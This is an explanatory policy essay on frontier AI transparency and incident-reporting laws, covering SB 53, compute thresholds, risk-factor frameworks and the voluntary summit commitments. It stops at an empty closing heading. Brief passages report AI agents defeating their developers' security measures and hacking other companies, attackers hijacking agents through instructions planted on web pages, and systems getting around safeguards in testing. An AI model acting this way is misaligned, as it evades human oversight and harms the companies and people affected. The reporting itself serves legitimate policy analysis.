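# Transparency and incident-reporting laws for frontier AI and the case from shared risk factors

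## Frontier AI models and the kinds of rule that can govern them

Transparency and incident-reporting laws for frontier AI require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report certain serious incidents to the government. California passed the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, with effect from January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), and the European Union's AI Act includes related duties.

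Part of the case for these laws rests on risk factors, conditions that make harm more likely or more severe without being harms themselves. One is that developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Critics reply that a company can publish plans and file reports without making its models any safer. The law is still changing. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported that Newsom planned an executive order to prepare state agencies for stricter AI safety bills before the legislature had passed them.

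### What a frontier model is

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code and operating a web browser, whereas older AI programs did one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make it. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that adds a chat window, filters and web access to a model such as GPT-5.

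A frontier model is one of the most capable of these models at a given time. This definition is awkward for a statute because newer models can surpass a model within a year, even if it hasn't changed, and experts may disagree about which models qualify today. Lawmakers have therefore looked for a definition based on something they can count.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

They settled on training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, while 20,000 such chips running nonstop at full speed would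 need about 58 days.

The research group Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy for what models can do, because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues report that a tenfold increase in training compute has tended to improve performance by a predictable amount, from small research models up to the largest ones, though this observed pattern could break down. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas it can find out what the model can do only by testing it afterwards, and the tests are imperfect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) treats the compute threshold as a first filter, an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. A threshold of 10^26 operations can serve this purpose even if models don't become dangerous at exactly that point.

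California's threshold of 10^26 operations also appeared in a 2023 United States executive order, which required reports on models above it until a later administration revoked the order. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth as much, and presumes that models above that line pose "systemic risk". Epoch AI's estimates, charted in Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both from 2025, above California's threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* was wrong to state that no current model reached it.

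A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* is 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. A developer whose training runs grew at that rate would go from the European threshold of 10^25 to the Californian threshold of 10^26 in under two years. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The legislature then decides.

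Reasoning at run time is a more awkward problem, because it lets a model gain ability without any more training. Many current models work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard tasks when they have more computing power for those steps. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb, counting in powers of ten:

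effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra run-time compute

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times (10^4) the usual computing power for each answer may perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Legally, it is still a 10^24 model, at one hundredth of California's threshold.

The calculation is rough, and Ord points to limits on it. Many methods stop improving after a certain amount of extra computation, the gains are largest where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and whoever runs the model pays for the extra computation on every use. But the point at which improvement stops has been rising. OpenAI, for example, demonstrated its o3 model with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model.

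SB 53 closes part of the gap, because its computing total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to reason at length. The total does not include the computing a model uses when it reasons at run time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found the same omission in the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory approach. The law could therefore cover one of a large developer's models but not another that is comparably capable. Ord argues that amending the threshold would be hard, because a limit on run-time computing would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

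### Developers and deployers

The company that trains a model, the developer, is often not the company that puts it into use, the deployer. For example, an insurer might pay for access to another firm's model and run a customer-service chatbot on it. The insurer can decide what the chatbot is for, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers use it. It cannot retrain the underlying model, and it may know little about how the developer tested for dangerous abilities beyond what the developer has published. Some companies are both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is when it trains GPT-5 and runs ChatGPT.

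SB 53 places its duties on developers. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The insurer has no duties under the act, even if it runs its chatbot badly. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model also appears to fall outside the act, because the definition depends on the computing power that the developer itself has used.

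The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer that uses a new model only internally, for example to write its own software, has not deployed it under this definition.

One reason to start with developers is that a duty on them reaches few firms, and those firms have the missing information. Stanford HAI finds that frontier systems come increasingly from a small number of organisations, and that the most capable systems are also the least transparent.

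### Three families of harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, and some use it in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks largely on its own, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The gravest malicious use is making weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

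A malfunction can cause harm that nobody intended, as when an AI system invents a fact, writes faulty code or gives bad medical advice. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities for this. By September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) was citing AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security measures and to hack other companies, in some instances undetected for months. Those episodes are malfunctions whether or not they meet the stricter definition of loss of control.

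Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, and they can arise even when every system works as its makers intended. For example, employers may hire fewer young writers, or people may lose the habit of checking AI output. Such harms are hard to capture in an incident report because no single model or incident causes them. The EU's AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk from the high-impact capabilities of the most powerful models, which includes much that Bengio and colleagues would classify as malicious use or malfunction.

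The families overlap. A cyberattack may begin with a criminal's instructions or with an AI agent exceeding the instructions it was given, and the victim may not be able to tell which.

### Four kinds of rule

Suppose that a model could help someone with little training to make a dangerous virus. A government could respond at several points.

A law could regulate the sale of synthetic DNA instead of the AI model. Many researchers buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. A screening rule would require those companies to check who is buying and compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms before shipping anything. The rule would work whether the buyer learned from a chatbot or a textbook, and it would require nothing of AI developers. But it would address only one hazard, meaning one particular way in which AI could cause harm, and would not help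 against a cyberattack.

An outcome duty requires a developer to reach a stated level of safety or avoid a stated result, by whatever means it chooses. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes one in the RAISE bill as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer whose model would plainly help the virus-maker could have broken that rule even if all its paperwork was in order. Future of Privacy Forum classes the provision as strict liability, which goes too far, because "unreasonable" leaves room to argue about what a careful developer would have done. The greater difficulty is that an enforcer needs some way to tell when a risk has become unreasonable. Bengio and colleagues note that developers' safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical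 risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

A procedural duty requires a company to plan, check or document something, but sets no required level of safety. Under SB 53, for example, a large frontier developer must review its frontier AI framework (its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk) at least once a year. A company may meet this review duty even if its rules are weak and it leaves them unchanged. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose about how they handle catastrophic risk. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) has since gone further, recommending that the state itself set baseline safety standards.

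Duties to disclose or report are also procedural, since they don't require any particular level of safety, but they are meant to get information out of the company. Companies disclose information to the public but report it to an authority, which may keep it confidential. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident, a type of event listed in the law, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone had used the model to release the virus, the report would come too late for the first victims, but officials might still learn from it what to look for next.

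Statutes can combine these rules. For example, a law requiring DNA companies to report suspicious orders would use a reporting duty to address a single hazard.

### Main measures, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, issue the Bletchley Declaration | Bengio and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Sixteen AI developers sign voluntary safety commitments at the AI Seoul Summit | Bengio and colleagues |
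| August 1, 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Brookings |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese AI companies release voluntary safety pledges | Bengio and colleagues |
| January 2025 | Publication of the first *International AI Safety Report* | Bengio and colleagues |
| June 2025 | California's expert group publishes its report on frontier AI | State of California |
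| June 12, 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signs that December | Brookings |
| July 2025 | Publication of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Bengio and colleagues |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Future of Privacy Forum |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| February 2026 | Publication of the second *International AI Safety Report* | Bengio and colleagues |
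| September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813, on independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, on AI auditors | Governor of California |
| September 18, 2026 | Newsom orders recommendations on strengthening California's AI safety laws | State of California |
| November 18, 2026 | California publishes the recommendations, among them baseline standards and emergency shutdown authority | Governor of California |
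| December 1, 2026 | Newsom announces a further executive order for the following week | Wolffe |

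## Risk factors as distinct from particular hazards

Some conditions make weapons, cyberattacks and malfunctions all more likely, such as competition that pushes developers to release models before testing them properly. A measure aimed at one hazard, such as screening DNA orders, does not address these conditions. Since 2023, official assessments of AI have listed them separately, at first as "cross-cutting risk factors".

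### What makes something a risk factor

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, an October 2023 discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, describes risk factors as "technical and societal conditions that could aggravate a number of particular risks". It lists six. Models are hard to design safely for open-ended uses, their safety is hard to evaluate, and their use is hard to track. The industry has no settled safety standards, developers have too little incentive to reduce risk, and a few companies may come to dominate the market. The paper then covers particular dangers separately, under societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

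Governments at Bletchley also commissioned an international scientific assessment, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its chair. The interim version, Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a risk factor as a condition that raises the likelihood or the impact of risks. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, adds a definition of hazard: any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm. (The official lists often write "risk" where "hazard" would be more exact, as when they call cyberattacks a risk.)

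In road safety, for example, a head-on collision and a car hitting a pedestrian are hazards. Darkness is a risk factor, because it injures nobody by itself but makes both hazards more likely. It is also cross-cutting, because it affects more than one hazard. Careless screening by a DNA company is also a risk factor, but only for biological weapons.

### The eleven factors of May 2024

Bengio's interim report has seven technical factors:

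- People use general-purpose AI in too many ways for anyone to test them all.
- Developers understand little of how their models work internally.
- A model can act on goals that its developer did not intend.
- A faulty system can reach a very large number of users quickly.
- Methods for assessing risk are immature.
- Developers cannot prevent even plainly harmful behaviour in all circumstances.
- Some developers are building systems that act with increasing autonomy.

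Researchers found that chatbots were more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training data. This weakness is a risk factor across hazards because it is as useful to a fraudster as to someone who wants to make a poison.

The other four factors are societal, and they matter more for law because they concern companies and governments.

**Weak incentives.** Training a leading model is expensive, but serving one more user is cheap, so the developer with the best model can take most of the market quickly. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated $40 million and the cost of one query at a few cents. A developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose the market to one that doesn't. Countries can face the same pressure if they compete for AI companies by offering lax rules. The UK government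 compares the problem to carbon emissions because in both cases much of the damage falls on other people, so the company that causes it has too little reason to prevent it.

The evidence for this factor is mostly indirect. The direction of its effect is plausible, but nobody has measured the size. Bengio's 2025 edition relies on economic theory and on other industries, such as early commercial airlines, which sometimes cut corners on safety when their profit margins were thin. It notes that there is a lack of direct studies of safety spending in the AI market, and that a risky release can also damage a developer's reputation.

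**Slow regulation.** A legislature may need years to pass a major law, while the best models improve from month to month. A rule can be out of date by the time it takes effect. Compute thresholds, for example, became partly outdated once models began to gain ability from reasoning at run time. The central warning of the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations assessment from July 2026, was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. "Safeguards" may cover more than law, so the warning only partly supports this factor.

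Slow regulation also differs from the other factors in that it only prolongs existing dangers, specifically those that a prompt law would have reduced. If the prompt law would have been a bad one, the delay does no harm. This is one side of the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is clear and waiting for it.

**Opacity can obscure liability.** A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, but that reason weakens if victims can't show who was at fault. Suppose a defect in a model would cost customers $10 million, and they would have a one in ten chance of proving the developer responsible. The developer's expected liability is $1 million. A $2 million test that would catch the defect is then a bad investment for the developer, even though it would save society a net $8 million.

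Bengio's 2025 edition separates two sources of this opacity. Algorithmic transparency is how well people can know why a model produced its output. Institutional transparency is how much the company discloses its data, safety measures and decisions. A law can order a company to publish its test results, but not an explanation that its own scientists don't have. Responsibility is also spread across data suppliers, developers and deployers, so even a fully open company might not be the right one to sue.

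**The difficulty of tracking models.** A developer can monitor customers who use a model through its servers and cut off their access, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model, remove its safety features and run it privately. The 2025 edition notes that one of the largest open models of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, fits on a USB stick. Keeping the weights secret gives only partial protection. The UK government cites Alpaca, an open model that was trained on the responses of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but lacked its safety features.

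The four societal factors reinforce one another. When nobody can track a model's use, victims struggle to show who harmed them, which weakens liability and gives developers less reason to be careful. Adding up separate estimates of each factor's effect would therefore count some of the same harm several times.

### How the list changed

By January 2025 the "risk factors" had become "general challenges for risk management and policymaking", six technical and four societal. The technical list shrank because Bengio's team merged unintended goals with harmful behaviour. Autonomous agents, which had improved quickly over the previous year, moved from last place to first. Between May and December 2024, the best score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 26% to 42%. The societal list gained market concentration, and tracking became part of the item on opacity and liability.

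The new name, "challenge", fits some items better than the old one did. Immature safety tests, for example, leave people unable to tell how dangerous a model is, which is a challenge for whoever decides whether to release it, but they don't make the model more dangerous. The drawback is that "challenge", unlike the old name, doesn't imply that the condition raises the likelihood or severity of harm.

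In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues regrouped the material into ten challenges in four categories:

- **Gaps in scientific understanding.** Training objectives capture only part of what developers want, researchers can't reliably explain a model's outputs, and tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards.
- **Information asymmetries.** Developers often don't disclose their training data, and high costs and limited access keep outsiders from replicating or checking their work.
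- **Market failures.** Competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety, and it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.
- **Institutional design and coordination.** AI develops faster than governments act, many sectors depend on the same few models, and both the models and their harms cross borders.

The information category is the most distinct addition. Outsiders' ignorance had earlier been a reason why liability or tracking failed, but it is now a growing problem in its own right. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020, which makes independent replication too expensive for most researchers. They also note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public.

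Several items have changed place more than once:

| Item | UK government, October 2023 | Bengio, May 2024 | Bengio, January 2025 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | Risk factor | Societal factor | Societal challenge | Market failure |
| Slow regulation | Partly, as missing safety standards | Societal factor | Societal challenge | Institutional challenge |
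| Opacity and liability | Part of tracking | Societal factor | Societal challenge | Divided between information asymmetries and market failures |
| Tracking | Risk factor | Societal factor | Part of opacity and liability | Part of dependence on a few models |
| Autonomy | Discussed under capabilities | Technical factor | Technical challenge | No item of its own |
| Market concentration | Risk factor | Systemic risk | Both systemic risk and societal challenge | Institutional challenge, as dependence on a few models |

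### What removing a shared factor would save

Cross-cutting risk factors are appealing targets because one measure against such a factor could reduce several hazards at once. The size of this benefit depends on numbers that nobody has, but an invented example shows what to look for.

Suppose that in a given year the probability of a major AI-assisted cyberattack is 1%, that of the release of an AI-designed virus is 0.5%, and that of a serious loss of control is 0.2%. Suppose also that one factor, say careless testing under competitive pressure, has doubled all three probabilities. Without it they would be 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.1%.

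| Measure | Cyberattack | Virus | Loss of control | Total | Saving in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Remove the factor | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Halve the largest hazard | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.5 |
| Remove a tenth of the factor's effect | 0.95% | 0.475% | 0.19% | 1.615% | 0.085 |

(Adding the probabilities is a shortcut. If the three events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1.69%, so the shortcut does little harm while the numbers are small.)

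Removing the factor beats halving the largest hazard, 0.85 points to 0.5. But a law seldom removes a factor. If it takes away only a tenth of the factor's effect, it saves 0.085 points, about a sixth of what the narrow measure saves. In general:

saving = share of the factor's effect removed × (total with the factor − total without it)

A measure against this factor would have to remove about 59% of its effect (0.5 ÷ 0.85) to match the narrow measure. A broad factor does not necessarily have a large effect. A weak measure against a broad factor can still be worth having if it is cheap, or if no strong measure against the largest hazard exists, but that requires a separate argument.

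Severity can change the ranking. If the cyberattack and the virus would each kill 100 people and the loss of control would kill 10,000, the expected deaths per year are 1, 0.5 and 20. Removing the factor saves 10.75 expected deaths per year, while halving only the risk of losing control, the least likely of the three events, saves 10. Removing the factor is then only slightly better, because nearly all the expected harm comes from one hazard.

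The reductions from removing overlapping risk factors also can't simply be added together. Suppose two factors each double the chance of a cyberattack, which is 1% with both present. Removing either one would lower the chance by 0.5 percentage points, and removing both would lower it by 0.75 points, to 0.25%. Advocates for removing each factor could truthfully claim a 0.5-point reduction, but adding their claims would wrongly imply that removing both eliminates the risk.

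The 2025 edition found no fully validated, systematic way to assess how severe or how likely the harms of general-purpose AI are. An official list of risk factors can therefore support the claim that a factor affects many hazards, but it can't show how much the factor increases them or how much of its effect a given law would remove.

### Autonomy, market concentration and loss of control

Some conditions are hard to classify as either risk factors or hazards. A useful test for whether a condition is a hazard is whether it would still hurt anyone if every other hazard disappeared.

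By that test, autonomy is a risk factor. An AI agent that books the right flight without supervision is autonomous and harms nobody, but autonomy can make other hazards worse. When a chatbot only suggests code, a person has to run it and may notice a mistake. An agent that runs its own code removes that check. Agents can also automate scams and hacking, and attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions on a web page that it will read. The 2025 edition cites research in which systems that refused harmful requests as chatbots still behaved harmfully as agents. Autonomy therefore affects the risks of accidents, misuse and loss of control.

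Market concentration is both a hazard and a risk factor, and the official lists have filed it in several places. Customers of a dominant company may have less choice and less say over their personal data, which are harms even if every model works perfectly. Concentration also spreads other harms, because a fault in one widely used model can reach hospitals and banks at the same time. The 2025 edition adds that a company too important to fail may take larger risks if it expects a government rescue, though the evidence from other industries is mixed.

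Loss of control is a hazard because it is an event that could cause great harm. It can also be a risk factor for cyberattacks, since a system that nobody can stop might attack computer networks. Both labels are correct, but using both in one calculation counts some cases twice. If half of the loss-of-control cases in the example above were cyberattacks already included in the 1%, the true total would be 1.6% rather than 1.7%.

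### The objection from system safety

Engineers who work on aircraft and railways have a more basic complaint about lists like these. In their tradition, called system safety, accidents arise from the way machines, people and organisations interact, often without any single part failing. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied this view to the January 2025 edition a week after it came out, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

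Dobbe's main criticism is that the field mistakes reliability for safety. A reliable component does what its makers intended, but that is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. Reliable facial recognition can be dangerous because a persecutor can use it to identify the people they are targeting. AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, yet flying stays safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe also objects that Bengio's team defined an AI "system" to include the model, the interface and the filters but not the user. That definition obscures remedies such as staff training, working procedures and bans on some uses. On this view, even dividing risk factors into technical and societal ones is a mistake, since accidents result from the two together.

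Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in March 2024, that AI safety is not a model property. They compared making a model that can't be misused to making a computer "that can't be used for bad things" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2024). A polite email asking for payment can be legitimate or fraudulent depending on who sends it, and the model that drafts it may have no way to tell who is asking. Narayanan also reviewed the UK discussion paper and advised on all three international reports, and Kapoor helped write the last two.

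Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a regulator who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

The best reply is to accept much of this but reject the word "never". O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place of use, and that a blanket rule favouring either is unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call these "upstream" and "downstream" safety. Upstream safety concerns what a model might do in any context, such as explaining how to make a bomb.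 Downstream safety concerns a particular context of use, such as a self-driving car's roads and speed limits.

Upstream measures are hardest to replace in cases of misuse. A hospital with a flawed model can retrain its staff and change its procedures, or follow Dobbe's advice and choose a simpler model. A terrorist who has downloaded a model won't take such precautions, and there is no deployer to impose them. But if the developer filtered dangerous biology out of the training data, the model may never have learned it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering worked.

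The objection does change how to read the arithmetic, because the same factor can double a hazard in one setting and barely affect it in another. Poor understanding of a model's internals matters much more when the model helps decide which patient a doctor sees first than when it writes poems. No single multiplier applies to a model in every setting, so an estimate for a shared factor has to be made for a particular use. The objection also shows why developers should share information with the organizations that use their models, since a hospital can't design safe procedures around a model's faults until the developer tells it what they are.

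## Voluntary company commitments at the AI summits

Governments asked developers to disclose their safety work before any law required it. A summit commitment is a public promise that companies or governments make at an international meeting, in a published text that names the signers. No court enforces it, and there is no fine for breaking it. Any effect it has comes through reputation, because journalists, customers, employees and officials can compare a company's conduct with its promise. To do that, they need a promise specific enough to break and some way to see whether the company has broken it.

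### Bletchley and the first safety policies

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned disinformation, deliberate misuse and loss of control. They attributed these dangers partly to a shared cause, which is that nobody fully understands what the models can do.

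No company signed the declaration. The governments only "encourage" developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. That wording is too vague for anyone to judge whether a developer has complied.

A few days earlier, the British hosts had made a more detailed request in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed nine kinds of safety practice but stressed that none was mandatory. Six matched promises that many leading companies had made in July 2023, such as testing models, securing their weights and labelling AI-made content. The other three were monitoring for misuse, checks on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", which became the core of the later commitments. Under capability scaling, a developer decides in advance which test results would mean that a model is too dangerous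 and which safeguards it would then add. It also prepares to pause if those safeguards aren't ready. The UK government asked for thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also suggested a lower warning threshold, so that a developer doesn't overshoot the real one.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their safety policies at the UK government's request, according to the government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's summit page also lists a policy from Inflection. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge scored the policies against recommended practices and gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Anthropic was the only company that had already published a capability-scaling policy. The centre relied on the companies'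 own accounts, so a high score means that a company described its practices fully, but is little evidence of how the company behaves.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, was harsher. Its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) called most of the government's requests fine but judged none of the companies' policies close to adequate. It also criticized the requests for omitting independent risk assessments, which is slightly unfair because the government's list does mention outside evaluators and independent audits, though only as options.

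### The Seoul commitments, step by step

At the next summit, in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced on May 21, 2024, that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI); Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; Zhipu.ai from China; Mistral AI from France; and Cohere from Canada. Rama (2024) noted that the pledges are not legally binding.

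The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses. Suppose that a signer is building a model that might help a novice make a dangerous virus. It has promised to do the following:

1. **Assess the risk** before releasing the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training (clause I).
2. **Set a threshold** at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards (II). The company must explain how it chose the threshold, give concrete examples and monitor how close the model is to it.
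3. **Plan safeguards** to keep the risk below the threshold, including security for unreleased weights (III).
4. **Hold the model back** if the safeguards fall short. The company may proceed only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (IV).
5. **Keep improving** these methods, and give named people the responsibility and resources to carry them out (V and VI).
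6. **Publish** how it is doing all this, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society (VII). It should still share more detail with trusted parties such as its home government.
7. **Explain the role of outsiders**, such as governments and academics, in judging its risks and its compliance (VIII). The clause asks how they are involved "if at all", so a company could answer that they aren't.

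The signers also promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. That gave outsiders a date to check.

Clause IV comes close to an outcome duty, because the company commits to keeping risk below a stated level. But the company chooses that level, and its home government has a say only "as appropriate". Signers may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. A company whose model crosses the virus threshold could therefore add safeguards, hold the model back, or raise the threshold and explain why. Raising the threshold has a drawback for the company, which would have to defend the change in public just after a bad test result.

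The publication clause is also vague about who should learn what, and when. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses this question for the period before a model is finished, when outsiders know least about it.

Most of the promises address shared risk factors:

| Promise | Clause | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks throughout a model's life | I | Risk factor: gaps in testing |
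| Set thresholds and hold back models that exceed them | II and IV | Risk factor: weak incentives |
| Secure unreleased weights | III | Risk factor: difficulty of tracking models |
| Improve methods of assessment | V | Risk factor: immature methods |
| Publish, and share more with governments | VII | Risk factor: information asymmetry |
| Explain the role of outsiders | VIII | Risk factor: information asymmetry |
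| Help users recognise AI-made sound and images | Introduction | Hazard: deceptive content |

None of the eight clauses mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Each company chooses the hazards for its own framework. In a November 2025 update, Bengio found that the frameworks focused mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. A hazard that no company chooses has no threshold, however severe it is. According to the UK government, ministers in Seoul planned to work on shared risk thresholds, which would have reduced the companies' freedom to set their own.

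### The Hiroshima reports and the later summits

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, produced a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process, under Japan's presidency. A reporting framework followed in 2025. Participating organisations answer a common set of questions about matters such as risk assessment and security, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks do, because each Seoul signer organises its document in its own way.

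Companies still supply the answers themselves. Bengio cites an OECD analysis of 20 participating organisations, most of which combined measurements with expert judgement. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether the controls they described matched real-world results, so readers often can't tell whether a company's stated practices work.

The frameworks promised at Seoul were due by the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Three days before the summit opened, the British government added more signers, including the Chinese developer MiniMax (MLex, 2025). By November 2025, at least 12 companies had frameworks, including 10 of the 16 original signers. The Paris summit focused less on severe risks than earlier summits had, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its main declaration. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies pledged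 to share data on how people use AI and to test models better in more languages. Better testing in neglected languages could help address a real weakness, but the pledges added no limits on dangerous models.

Governments returned to that subject after AI systems got around safeguards in testing. Leaders cited such episodes in September 2026 in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body.

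### The Paris Call of November 2026

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The official lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omitted Sakana AI. Canada had said the text remained open to new endorsements, which may explain the extra governments.

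*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States took part in the discussions but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Only five of the sixteen original Seoul companies are on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

The Paris Call goes further than the Seoul commitments in some ways. It names cyber misuse, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. All signers promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise has no effect in countries without such standards.

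Other passages are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On serious incidents, the signers "recognize the value" of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

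The text sets no deadline for any of this. It also contains no shared risk limits, two and a half years after ministers in Seoul planned to work on them. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

### Whether competitors can trust one another's promises

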